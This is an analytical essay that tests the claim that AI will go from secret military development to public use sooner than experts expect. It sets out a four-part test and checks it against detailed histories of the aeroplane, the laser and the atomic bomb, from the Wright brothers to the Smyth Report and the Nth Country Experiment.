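# Historical analogies between AI and technologies that moved from secret military development to public use

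## What does the comparison claim, and what would a technology have to show to fit it?

Writers often explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with an older technology, usually the aeroplane, atomic energy, the laser, the computer or the internet. Some want to convey how large AI's effects could be, some want a model for regulating it, and others want a forecast. In its strongest form, the forecast is that AI will repeat the history of the great technologies of the twentieth century. On this account, governments developed those technologies in secret and for war, and the specialists of the day thought them distant or impossible. Yet ordinary people were soon flying, computing and going online, years before anyone had predicted. In the same way, the AI capabilities that a few companies and governments now keep to themselves will reach everybody sooner than the experts think.

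No standard text appears to argue this whole claim, which is much bolder than any of its parts. The parts come from different writers, none of whom defends the whole. Journalists supply the military origins. Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), a feature on federal technology spending, goes back to 1943, when the US Army needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them. The Army paid for ENIAC, a room-sized machine of about 18,000 vacuum tubes that became the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. The historian Matthew Hersch told Nextgov that the digital electronic computer "would not exist" without American government support. Weinberger (2007), in *The Most Important Future Military Technologies*, credits Pentagon research money with the internet and the Global Positioning System (GPS), though she also lists other things it paid for, including psychic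 spies. The idea that powerful technologies spread whatever anyone does probably comes from *The Coming Wave*, by Bhaskar and Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They argue that breakthroughs become cheaper and more common until they are part of ordinary life: "Proliferation like this is the default". The failed predictions come from authors such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who collected several in a 2017 essay.

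The nuclear comparison is especially prominent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Some study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had one. Others deal with deterrence, treaties or domestic safety rules. The comparison is also common outside academic journals. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects commissioned papers on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and some of them relate that race to the nuclear revolution. Students encounter the same material in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*,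 a course reading on arms control, armies' adoption of electricity and environmental treaties.

The technology a writer compares AI to tends to determine the policy they recommend. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses little risk, he thinks the internet's governance model may be enough. For AI that is dangerous but easy to acquire, he points to genetic engineering and advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

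An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), written by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, examined how the US government managed nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber technology (including the internet) and biotechnology. According to Hatz, it considered whether the government had kept its lead, supported peaceful use and reduced the risk of catastrophe, and how it had dealt with commercial interests. Allen and Chan concluded from the nuclear case that a shock of that size briefly makes radical policies thinkable, though most of them fail. The lesson from aviation is bleaker. Simonite (2017), who covered the study for Wired, recalled that the great powers banned the military use of aircraft at The Hague in 1899 but let the ban lapse five years later, before the First World War. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen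 told him. This history is useful, but it concerns how a government manages a technology once it matters, rather than how soon the public gets access to it.

### The four-part test

To check the forecast against a real technology, it helps to break it into four questions:

1. Was the technology secret?
2. Was it military?
3. Did it reach the public?
4. Did it do so sooner than people at the time forecast?

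A technology fits the comparison only if all four answers are yes. If any answer is no, the technology may still support a narrower claim, such as that armies are good customers for untried machines.

Secret development means that a state or company deliberately withholds the existence or technical content of its work. Classification is narrower. It means that a government legally restricts information to people it has cleared to see it. A company that tells nobody how it trained its latest model is developing in secret, though no law requires it to. Military funding doesn't prove secrecy either, since armed forces also pay for research that is published. So even if Hersch's remark about ENIAC is entirely correct, it settles only the question of military origins.

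Technology moves between military and civilian use in both directions, so a technology can have a long military history without having started in the military. A spin-off is a civilian use of something first developed for the military. For example, the Wilkinson boring machine, which came largely from cannon-making, made James Watt's steam engine possible. A spin-on is a military use of something first developed for civilians. Engineers first built internal combustion engines for factories and private transport, and armies later put them into tanks and aircraft. More recently, manufacturers sold small four-rotor drones for aerial photography and hobby flying, and soldiers in Ukraine now use them to spot artillery targets and drop grenades.

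The question about forecasts is the hardest to answer honestly. It requires a prediction about the same event, made by someone who knew the field and recorded beforehand. Secrecy makes this harder, because people who had never heard of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos were bound to be surprised by what it produced. Their surprise shows only that the work was kept secret. The useful forecasts come from insiders, or from outsiders judging work done in the open.

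### Arrival and diffusion

Even a sound forecast of when a technology will arrive does not predict how fast it will spread. Arrival is the first working version of a technology, and diffusion is its spread from its first holders to other states, firms and individuals. Thomas Edison had a practical light bulb in 1879, but most American households did not have electric lighting until decades later. An engineer who predicted in 1878 that the bulb was twenty years away would have been badly wrong about its arrival, but his mistake would not have shown how long it takes to wire a country's houses. Many of the famous failed predictions are about whether or when something could be built, so they are not evidence about how fast it would then spread.

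Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, make a similar separation. They are interested in technological developments that unexpectedly overturn a government's planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain and force a major response, and they sort these surprises by the point in a technology's life at which they strike:

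- Revolutionary science can emerge, as penicillin did in 1928.
- A breakthrough can come at a time nobody expected. Their case is the first Soviet atomic bomb, which exploded in August 1949, years before American intelligence had expected it (at least five, on their count).
- People can find an unintended use for a technology, as soldiers did with hobby drones.
- Under "unexpected diffusion and adoption", a technology can spread faster or more widely than norms and standards can follow.
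- Side effects can surface long afterwards. The printing press needed some fifty years to spread across Europe before it upset anybody's power, and asbestos had many industrial uses before doctors linked it to cancer.
- Several technologies can compound one another, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones.

The Soviet bomb is an odd fit for this list. Langan Riekhof and Lin count it as a surprise of emergence, presumably because it was new to Washington. But the first working bomb had existed since 1945, so the Soviet bomb of 1949 was a case of diffusion to a rival state, and it did come sooner than forecast. Their evidence on diffusion to the public is thinner. Their observation that smartphones and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have spread around the world quickly, while older inventions took decades, is fair. But they name no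 forecast that this speed beat, so the last question of the test remains unanswered.

Their paper also weakens the supposed link between secrecy and surprise. The Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025, but most AI researchers took it calmly because signs had been visible for months in academic papers, patents and commercial activity. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the officials' surprise on too little contact with researchers and a failure of imagination. They think the emergence of a technology is itself now less likely to surprise anyone, because most innovation happens openly. The Hoover Institution's summary of the paper adds that many surprises now start in civilian laboratories and firms, "often in the open record from day one". If that is right, officials can be surprised without any secret project, so their surprise does not confirm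 that a technology began in secret military development.

### Access to what, and for whom?

A technology can reach the public to different degrees. Outsiders may know that it exists, know how it works, be able to use it, or be able to make or own it. These do not always happen in that order. Drivers can use GPS without knowing how it determines their position, and the US government still owns the satellites. Anyone can read in outline how an atomic bomb works, but the public cannot use, make or own one.

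With AI, the gaps between these degrees are wide. A company can announce a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, but keep it for its own staff. It can sell access through a website, which lets customers use the model without seeing its parameters, the numbers set by training. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Even then, users have a copy of the model but could not necessarily train another. How bold it is to predict that "the public will soon have it" therefore depends on which of these degrees is meant.

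It matters just as much who the outsiders are. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but no private individual has acquired one in the eighty years since the first bomb. The Soviet test is therefore evidence that powerful technology spreads to other governments, but not that it reaches everyone else. Bhaskar and Suleyman partly concede this, writing that in earlier eras a steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant was so costly to build that the most powerful technologies generally stayed with governments and a rich elite. They expect AI to reach everyone, "billionaires and street hustlers" alike, because it is getting radically cheaper. That may well be true, but the prediction rests on AI's falling price, and in their own historical examples high prices kept powerful technologies in few hands.

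### What people conclude about AI

Those who make the comparison draw three conclusions from it. One is that secrets do not hold, so wide access will come soon. The best evidence that secrets do not hold comes from before any bomb project existed. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet because he saw what it might do in war. News of fission became public in January 1939, and within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had independently realised that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him, and Joliot-Curie's team chose to publish. By the end of April the New York Times had written about huge fission explosions and German officials had held a secret meeting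 on the subject. Szilard's idea had not leaked; once fission was known, other capable physicists could easily reach it themselves.

Soviet spies later got much of the rest. Hatz reports Ord's inference that even if AI projects had security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. That inference covers spread to rivals, not to the public. Suleyman makes the wider claim in *The Coming Wave*, where he counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies with many uses across the economy, that spread across the globe. A review published by Air University, the US Air Force's school for officers, finds that the book overstates the threat from AI. The list has a plainer weakness as evidence, because it was unlikely to include a technology that had stayed in a few hands.

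Another conclusion is that governments should prepare early because experts get caught by surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend working out rules and response plans before a technology matures, and giving decision-makers an official contrarian to argue for the unlikely case. This advice doesn't depend on the technology having secret or military origins, or on experts expecting breakthroughs too late. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that people can also expect too much, since plenty of announced breakthroughs, such as cold fusion, come to nothing. Preparing early makes sense even if we assume only that the timing is uncertain, which is a much safer assumption than that the technology will arrive sooner than forecast.

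The remaining conclusion is that the state will take control of AI, as it did of the bomb. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a government project for AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, objects that most military technologies never followed the bomb's pattern.

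These conclusions are mostly hard to reconcile. If the state takes AI over and guards it, the public's access shrinks, and the promise of wide access soon is wrong. If secrets do not hold, the guarded project leaks and loses much of its purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* starts from Los Alamos and warns that keeping AI models from foreign adversaries would take an unprecedented level of security. And if experts forecast as poorly as the call for early preparation assumes, there is little reason to trust anyone's confident prediction of either outcome. Only the claims about leaks and early preparation support each other. Ord uses the leaks to argue for starting safety work early, because with rivals so close behind, a team that put it off until the last moment would have almost no time to do it.

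People who expect AI to leak and people who expect states to control it can both accurately cite the atomic bomb, because its design reached Moscow but the weapon stayed in government hands. Part of their disagreement disappears once they specify whether secrecy is meant to keep out rival governments or private individuals. Governments still have to choose what to fund. One that expects AI to reach individuals within a few years has reason to spend on defences against misuse, while one that expects to keep control of the technology will spend on guarded sites and vetted staff.

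## Did secret military work produce the aeroplane and the laser?

Neither the aeroplane nor the laser came out of a secret military project, though armed forces took a close interest in both. The US government paid for an attempt to build each, but both times somebody with much less money succeeded first. The Wright brothers paid for their aeroplane with profits from their bicycle business, so the question of military origins is fairly easy to settle. The laser is harder to judge, because Theodore Maiman built the first one for $50,000 at a company that depended on defence contracts.

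### Langley, the Wrights and the War Department

In 1898, during the war with Spain, the US War Department granted $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had already flown large unmanned models. His full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December. Reporters watched both failures, so the project was not secret. Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four short flights at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. They later estimated that their machine had cost less than $1,000.

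Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* recounts that the Army had wasted $50,000 on Langley and was in no mood to welcome another inventor. In 1904 the Wrights made 105 flights over a pasture outside Dayton, Ohio, two of them lasting five minutes. In January 1905 they wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, offering the government either finished machines or everything they knew, with a licence to use their patents. They suggested using the machines for scouting and carrying messages in wartime. According to *Politics & Patents*, Nevin planned to take the letter to President Theodore Roosevelt in person because he knew how much Langley's failure had embarrassed the War Department. But he was out when the letter arrived, and his staff sent it to the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification.

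Dayton History Books' *U. S. Army Not Interested*, a chapter of Fred Kelly's authorised biography of the Wright brothers, reproduces the correspondence. The Board answered that it could not pay for experiments and that the Wrights had evidently not brought their machine "to the stage of practical operation", although they had not asked for money and had just described a machine that flew in circles and landed undamaged. They tried again in October 1905, the month they flew 24 miles without landing. This time the Board declined to act until someone produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers, called the Board's members "a bunch of asses" after this second refusal.

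The aeroplane still came closer to being a military secret than these refusals suggest. The brothers had wanted to offer their own government a world monopoly on their patents and unpublished knowledge. Chanute expected other armies to demand much the same, and in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905) he warned that the British war department would insist on "absolute secrecy" and probably forbid all patents. The Board turned the Wrights down because it did not believe them. If it had accepted their offer, the aeroplane might well have started out as classified American equipment.

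### Why the Wrights stopped flying

The Wrights made their last flight of 1905 on 16 October and did not fly again until May 1908. They stopped for commercial reasons. They had applied for a patent in 1903 but did not receive it until May 1906, and they worried that anyone who got a good look at the machine could copy it. According to Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an online museum, they required buyers to sign a contract before seeing a flight, though a buyer would owe nothing if the machine fell short. These terms seemed fair to the brothers but were awkward for officials, who would have to sign a contract for a machine that many people thought did not exist.

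In a letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote that the price worried him less than how to convince people without showing them so much that the machine looked easy to copy. He added that a stranger, supposedly a newspaperman, had offered one of the brothers' friends $50 for a tip about the next flight, but the friend refused.

The Wrights developed their aeroplane partly in secret. Outsiders could easily learn that it existed, because local people had watched it from the road and from passing trams, and a beekeeping magazine had printed an eyewitness report in January 1905. But the Wrights withheld proof that it worked and the details of how it worked.

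The Wrights' secrecy hindered their dealings with Britain. In March 1905 they proposed a two-man scouting machine at £500 for every mile it covered in a trial flight. The War Office wanted its military attaché in Washington to see it fly first. The brothers offered him conversations with witnesses instead, and he replied that the War Office already had plenty of descriptions from people who claimed to have seen aeroplanes fly. After 24 letters, the British declined in December 1906. The Wrights suspected that Britain only wanted to keep an eye on a technology that threatened its safety as an island. They may have been right, but reluctance to buy a machine it hadn't seen fly would be enough to explain Britain's decision.

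France came closer to buying. In December 1905 a French agent took an option to buy one machine for a million francs, and the War Ministry put down a deposit of 25,000. A French commission then visited Dayton and made further demands, including flights at greater height. The brothers refused, and when the option lapsed in April 1906 they kept the deposit. They also failed to sell to Germany and Russia.

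After Roosevelt took a personal interest, the US Army broke the deadlock by publicly advertising for a flying machine on 23 December 1907, according to Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company. The Wrights had asked for $100,000 in May 1907 but signed for $25,000 in February 1908.

Wilbur flew in public at a racecourse near Le Mans on 8 August 1908, and Orville flew for the Army in Virginia in September. *The Decade After* argues that rival builders could read the Wrights' published patents, but did not fully understand the need to control an aircraft about all three axes (pitch, roll and yaw) until they watched these flights. This is plausible, and it makes the aeroplane an early example of tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to pass on in writing. But others were already flying in Europe without the Wrights' help. Alberto Santos-Dumont covered 60 metres in Paris in October 1906, and Henri Farman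 flew a one-kilometre circuit in January 1908. The brothers' silence probably slowed their rivals but did not prevent them from flying.

### How fast the aeroplane spread

Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909, in about 37 minutes, less than a year after Le Mans. By 1914 the world's makers had probably built a few thousand aeroplanes. Armies had not invented the aeroplane, but they paid for its mass production during the First World War. Britain sent about 60 aircraft to France in August 1914, and its air force had some 22,000 by the armistice. Britain, France and Germany together built roughly 150,000 during the war.

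The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane began in January 1914 and lasted about four months. A flying boat carried passengers one at a time across Tampa Bay in Florida. A daily service between London and Paris opened in August 1919 using converted wartime bombers, so it was a military spin-off in the strict sense.

The aeroplane arrived sooner than at least one insider expected, since Wilbur Wright had said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. But ordinary people's use of aircraft fell short of forecasts. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the US government's civil aviation office, called for a two-seat aeroplane that would sell for about $700, roughly the price of a car. No manufacturer managed it. Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that a combined aeroplane and motor car was coming. After the Second World War, American makers acted on similar optimism and built about 35,000 civil aircraft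 in 1946, mostly small private ones. Three years later they built about 3,500, because few families wanted to buy, store and learn to fly one.

The public gained access to flight as passengers, and even in the mid-1960s most Americans had never been on an aeroplane. On the four-part test, the aeroplane was not military in origin, and the only secrecy was the Wrights' limited commercial secrecy. It did reach the public, but the private aeroplanes that people confidently expected never became common.

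### Gould's notebook and the Pentagon's contract

A laser works by making atoms release light in step. Most atoms normally sit in their lowest energy state, but a strong lamp or an electric discharge can raise them until more are in a higher state than in a lower one. Light of the right wavelength then makes the raised atoms drop back and release more of the same light. Mirrors at either end send the light back and forth so that it builds up, and a small part escapes as a narrow beam. Charles Townes of Columbia University had already used the same principle with microwaves in 1954, in a device he called the maser.

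In September 1957 Townes began working out how to do it with visible light. The following month he asked Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, about a lamp. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) reports that the conversation alarmed Gould because he had been thinking along the same lines. By 13 November Gould had written a design in a notebook, under the name LASER, and taken it to a notary. The uses he listed included chemistry, communications and heating matter to the temperatures of nuclear fusion.

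Gould's secrecy began as a private matter. He wanted to be an inventor, and *The Discovery of the Laser* says he hoped to keep his ideas to himself. In 1958 he left Columbia without his doctorate and joined TRG, a defence contractor with about 100 employees. In early 1959 he and TRG's president took a proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had recently set up to back risky ideas. They asked for $300,000, and ARPA gave them $999,000.

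ARPA was already hoping for a superweapon. Its director had told Congress in May 1958 that the agency's work "might lead to a death ray", according to Hecht in *Half a Century of Laser Weapons*. The reviewers of TRG's proposal thought more modest uses justified the original request, namely communications, measuring distances and marking targets. The Pentagon then classified the project and refused Gould a security clearance because of his past involvement with communists, so he could not work on the programme he had proposed.

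It is less clear why the Pentagon classified Gould's laser proposal. In his account of laser weapons, Hecht says Gould suggested to ARPA that lasers might eventually destroy targets. But in *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*, Hecht says that the proposal did not mention laser weapons and that ARPA had already sent it out for review unclassified. He traces the decision to classify it to an argument between ARPA and Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. The two accounts are compatible if Gould talked about weapons in person but left them out of the document.

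The basic idea was public by then. Townes and his brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow, who worked at Bell Labs, had published it in *Physical Review* in December 1958. The Pentagon classified TRG's programme, but Gould still presented some unclassified calculations from it at a conference in June 1959. Bell's managers, afraid that the Pentagon would classify all laser research, encouraged their physicist Ali Javan to publish what he had. According to Seidel's history of military lasers in *Physics Today*, an Army research office asked as early as 1960 for TRG's work to be declassified, because it wanted lasers for guiding missiles.

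### Maiman's ruby

Maiman worked at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, where he had just built a ruby maser for the Army Signal Corps that was much smaller than earlier ones. In August 1959 he asked his managers for money to try to build a laser. According to Rawicz and Holonyak's *Theodore H. Maiman* (2014), the managers reluctantly gave him $50,000, nine months and one half-time technician.

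Maiman chose pink ruby, a material that Schawlow had publicly dismissed. Its useful red light comes from atoms dropping to their lowest energy state, so a lamp must first lift more than half of them out of that state for the laser to work. Schawlow was also discouraged by a Westinghouse physicist's estimate that only about 1% of the light the ruby absorbed produced useful red light. Maiman distrusted that figure, measured it himself and got nearly 100%. He still needed a lamp strong enough to lift the atoms, and he calculated that even the brightest arc lamp would barely sustain a continuous beam. So he settled for short pulses and bought a coiled flashlamp made for photographers.

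Theodore Maiman put a short ruby rod with silvered ends inside a coiled flash lamp, and the lamp inside a reflecting metal cylinder. The finished laser fitted in his hand. On 16 May 1960 he and his assistant, Irnee D'Haenens, raised the lamp's voltage step by step, and above 950 volts the ruby's red pulses suddenly grew much brighter.

Maiman built the first laser on company funds, as Bromberg says, but Rawicz and Holonyak point out that Hughes relied on government money for most of its projects and that its only spare cash came from overhead. Seidel observes in Physics Today that Hughes really had only one customer. Defence contractors usually recover their overhead through the prices they charge, so the Pentagon probably paid for much of the laser, although it hadn't ordered it.

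Maiman tried to publish at once. The editor of *Physical Review Letters*, tired of papers on masers, rejected his report without sending it to a referee. Hughes had heard, wrongly, that Columbia was about to succeed, so it held a press conference in New York on 7 July. A short note followed in *Nature* on 6 August. Extra testing and the editor's rejection kept the first laser out of public view for about seven weeks.

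Other laboratories copied Maiman's laser almost immediately. Isaac Abella, who was working on Columbia's laser, told a reporter by telephone that ruby could not have worked, but changed his mind when the reporter mentioned the flashlamp. Working from press reports, TRG had its own ruby laser within three weeks. At Bell Labs, Donald Nelson ordered a flashlamp like the one in a newspaper photograph. Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010) recall in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* that the photograph showed a different device from the one Maiman had used, but they still had a working laser by the start of August.

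They also say that Maiman's two short papers contained too little detail for anyone to reproduce his results. They think his first ruby may not have reached full laser action, and they quote a later paper in which Maiman and his co-workers admitted to "no clear-cut evidence" of the expected threshold. Whether or not they are right, his rivals had learned from the newspapers that ruby and a flashlamp were worth trying, and those who already had the skills and equipment needed to know little more. Bromberg counts five kinds of working laser by the end of 1960.

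### Did the secret route lose to the open one?

TRG had twenty times Maiman's budget and employed Gould, who had coined the word "laser", but Maiman built the first laser with the help of a part-time assistant. Secrecy hurt TRG by keeping Gould off his own project, and Hecht concludes that the quarrel over classification delayed both TRG and Bell.

But Columbia and Bell also lost, even though they published and talked fairly freely. Columbia's team was struggling with potassium vapour that darkened the glass and damaged the seals. Bell had the leading expert on ruby, but he had wrongly ruled it out. SPIE's *The light fantastic* also counts RCA and about half a dozen other important laboratories in the race. With that many competitors, any single one would probably have lost, whether or not its work was classified. TRG built a ruby laser within three weeks of hearing about Maiman's, so it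 evidently had the skill and equipment. It had lacked his idea of combining ruby with a flashlamp, and it is hard to see how classification kept its staff from thinking of that.

The winners were not especially open either. AT&T had filed for a patent before Schawlow and Townes submitted their paper. Maiman learned where his rivals were stuck at a conference in September 1959, then worried that his own paper on ruby's efficiency had given them a clue. The military also supported open research as well as secret work. The Air Force was funding Townes's unclassified work at Columbia, and the Navy sponsored the 1959 conference, after which Maiman returned to his laboratory convinced that the others were wrong.

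The evidence supports only the weaker claim that classification handicapped one competitor. Nobody can show that it determined who built the first laser. Bromberg doubts that spin-off is a useful idea for inventions of this kind, because the scientists saw the scientific, commercial and military uses at the same time. Gould's 1957 list of uses, which includes both chemistry and radar, supports her view.

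### What people predicted for the laser, and what they got

The laser's arrival is a poor example of experts being too cautious. In 2014, Rawicz and Holonyak plotted sources of coherent radiation by year and frequency, and found that the laser "should" have arrived in 2020, sixty years after it did. This was not a forecast, because they drew the trend line decades after the laser was built. In 1959, several well-funded teams expected to succeed soon. The best-documented failed prediction was Schawlow's, about which material would work first.

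Predictions of what the laser would do are easier to check. At the July 1960 press conference, Maiman named five kinds of use, and *Laser Evolution* (Hecht, 2009) compares them with later events. One was amplifying light, which lasers do by definition. The table lists the other four, along with the prediction that reporters preferred.

| Prediction in 1960 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Studying matter | Physicists used lasers almost at once, and several later won Nobel prizes for the work |
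| More communication channels | Beams through open air proved unreliable. Practical glass fibres came after 1970, and the first transatlantic fibre cable in 1988 |
| Communication in space | NASA ran tests in the mid-1960s, but successful links between spacecraft came decades later |
| Industry, chemistry and medicine | Companies were selling lasers in 1961, and doctors treated a patient's eye with one that December |
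| Death rays | Rangefinders and guided bombs within about fifteen years. The ray weapons themselves repeatedly failed |

Maiman had the general directions right, but he did not foresee the uses through which most people first came across a laser. The first shop scanner read a packet of chewing gum in an Ohio supermarket in June 1974, and compact disc players went on sale in Japan in October 1982, 22 years after the ruby laser. Nobody appears to have forecast either in 1960, so neither can be judged early or late against a prediction. D'Haenens joked that the laser was "a solution looking for a problem". Smithsonian Magazine's *Today We Use Lasers For Almost Everything* says that practical uses failed to keep up with early hopes of a revolution in communications and miraculous surgery.

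The death ray was both the most prominent and the worst forecast about the laser. Reporters pressed Maiman until he admitted that he could not rule one out, and he came home to a Los Angeles headline announcing it. When the Associated Press asked him again that October, he said that he didn't know, and that anything he had heard about other laboratories' work on destructive radiation "would be classified", according to the interview reproduced in Skulls in the Stars' *The first news report of the laser (1960)* (2020). GlobalSpec's *For Credible Lasers, See Inside* reports that by November 1962 a Sunday supplement was describing Army plans for a death-ray gun that a soldier could wear at his side.

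Officials believed in it too. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, said in 1962 that beam weapons would bring about "the technological disarmament of nuclear weapons". By 1980 the armed services had spent $1.5 billion on high-energy lasers. They had far more success with modest devices, and American aircraft were dropping laser-guided bombs in Vietnam less than a decade after Maiman's experiment. In 2014, 54 years after the headlines, the US Navy sent a small laser weapon to the Persian Gulf aboard a ship.

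By the four-part test, the laser was secret in only one of several competing projects. The military provided much of the funding but did not control the work that succeeded. The laser did reach the public, who can own lasers as well as benefit from other people's. The timing was mixed, since eye surgery came very quickly, while optical communication and ray weapons took far longer than the enthusiasts of 1960 expected.

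Two offshoots of laser research did begin in secret. In the mid-1950s Emmett Leith, working on a classified radar project at the University of Michigan, independently discovered the principle of holography, which records the full pattern of light coming from an object. He later used a laser to make three-dimensional images, and holograms became widely familiar. The gasdynamic laser, which ran on hot gas expanding at supersonic speed, first worked in 1966 and stayed classified until 1970. The Air Force later fitted a 400-kilowatt version into a military Boeing 707 and used it to shoot down an air-to-air missile. It was so large and complicated that critics called it a ten-ton watch, and the military did not develop it further.

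## What left the secret atomic project, and how fast?

Unlike the aeroplane and the laser, the atomic bomb began as a secret military project. The Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build it, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, compares the project's factories and workforce with those of the American car industry. Yet most Americans first learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

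That answers the first two questions of the four-part test. The other two, about public access and timing, have no single answer because knowledge of how to build a bomb, bombs in other countries, nuclear electricity and bombs in private hands spread at very different rates.

### What the physicists kept to themselves

Secrecy began among the physicists, well before the Army was involved. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Leo Szilard recalls writing to Frédéric Joliot-Curie on 2 February 1939. He proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss chain reactions privately, and publish nothing if uranium released neutrons when it split. Leading American and British physicists agreed that spring, but Joliot-Curie refused. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, he apparently did so because *Physical Review* had already published an American letter on the subject,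 which was sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year, and the historian Spencer Weart finds that their self-censorship became fairly complete only after that. By then journals had printed the discovery of fission, the French measurements of the neutrons it releases, and the American discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium.

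Some of the papers that physicists withheld could have mattered a good deal. Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that graphite works well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they had to get from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, and as Ord points out, the Germans do not seem to have noticed, so it is hard to say how much Fermi's silence achieved. Withholding papers also alerted Soviet physicists, who saw that prominent names had disappeared from the American journals and guessed why.

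### The Smyth Report

In March 1944 the project's leaders asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an account of the work for possible publication. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Supporters of publication had opposite aims. Some wanted citizens to know enough to judge atomic policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected thousands of former employees to start talking and wanted a clear limit on what they could say. In his foreword, he threatened anyone who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act.

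The report explained the basic nuclear physics and outlined how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. Groves also wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. As a result, the Hanford plutonium works got only two paragraphs, although it had taken a fifth of the project's resources (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the report "brilliantly misleading" because it made the bomb look like the work of physicists, when much of the difficulty lay in engineering and chemistry.

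One secret got out because editors tried to remove it from the Smyth Report after the first release. Xenon builds up inside a running reactor and absorbs its neutrons, an effect that nearly stopped Hanford from working. In 1962, Smyth's *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* listed this effect among the things he had withheld. But according to Ord, the first release included a sentence about the problem. The editors cut it from the second, and Soviet readers noticed the deletion when they compared the two versions line by line.

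Historians disagree about how much the report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it mainly confirmed what Soviet spies had already supplied. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's view that the report served as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers. These views can be reconciled, because stolen papers could go only to the few people the secret police trusted, whereas anyone could read the published report.

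Smyth thought that "the great disclosure", that an atomic bomb could be made, mattered more than either the spies or his report. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed this to everybody. Until then, any government paying for a bomb project had risked spending a fortune on something that might not work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

### Closing the books, and opening them again

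In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and told it to encourage private research while controlling technical information. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and the use of that material to generate power. Unusually for a secrecy law, it made such information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government, unless the Commission released it.

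In March 1946, according to APS News (2024), the editor of *Physical Review* sent to press a group of articles that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. In the following decade, the government declassified a great deal of information about reactors to promote civil nuclear power.

By the 1960s American officials wanted to know how much an outsider could work out from public information. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to build a bomb. It asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Two started and a third joined later, though no more than two worked on it at a time. When they needed a test result, they described the test in writing, and experienced weapons designers told them what would have happened.

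They chose an implosion design over the gun-type design used at Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another, partly because the gun design seemed too easy to show much. They finished their design after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. The participants later said the laboratory had told them that it would probably have exploded with a force similar to the Hiroshima bomb's.

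The experiment shows that capable newcomers could work out the secret of implosion about twenty years after Nagasaki. Their task was easier than that of a real weapons program, because they had a laboratory's computers and experts' answers to their questions. They also only had to design the bomb, without obtaining any plutonium.

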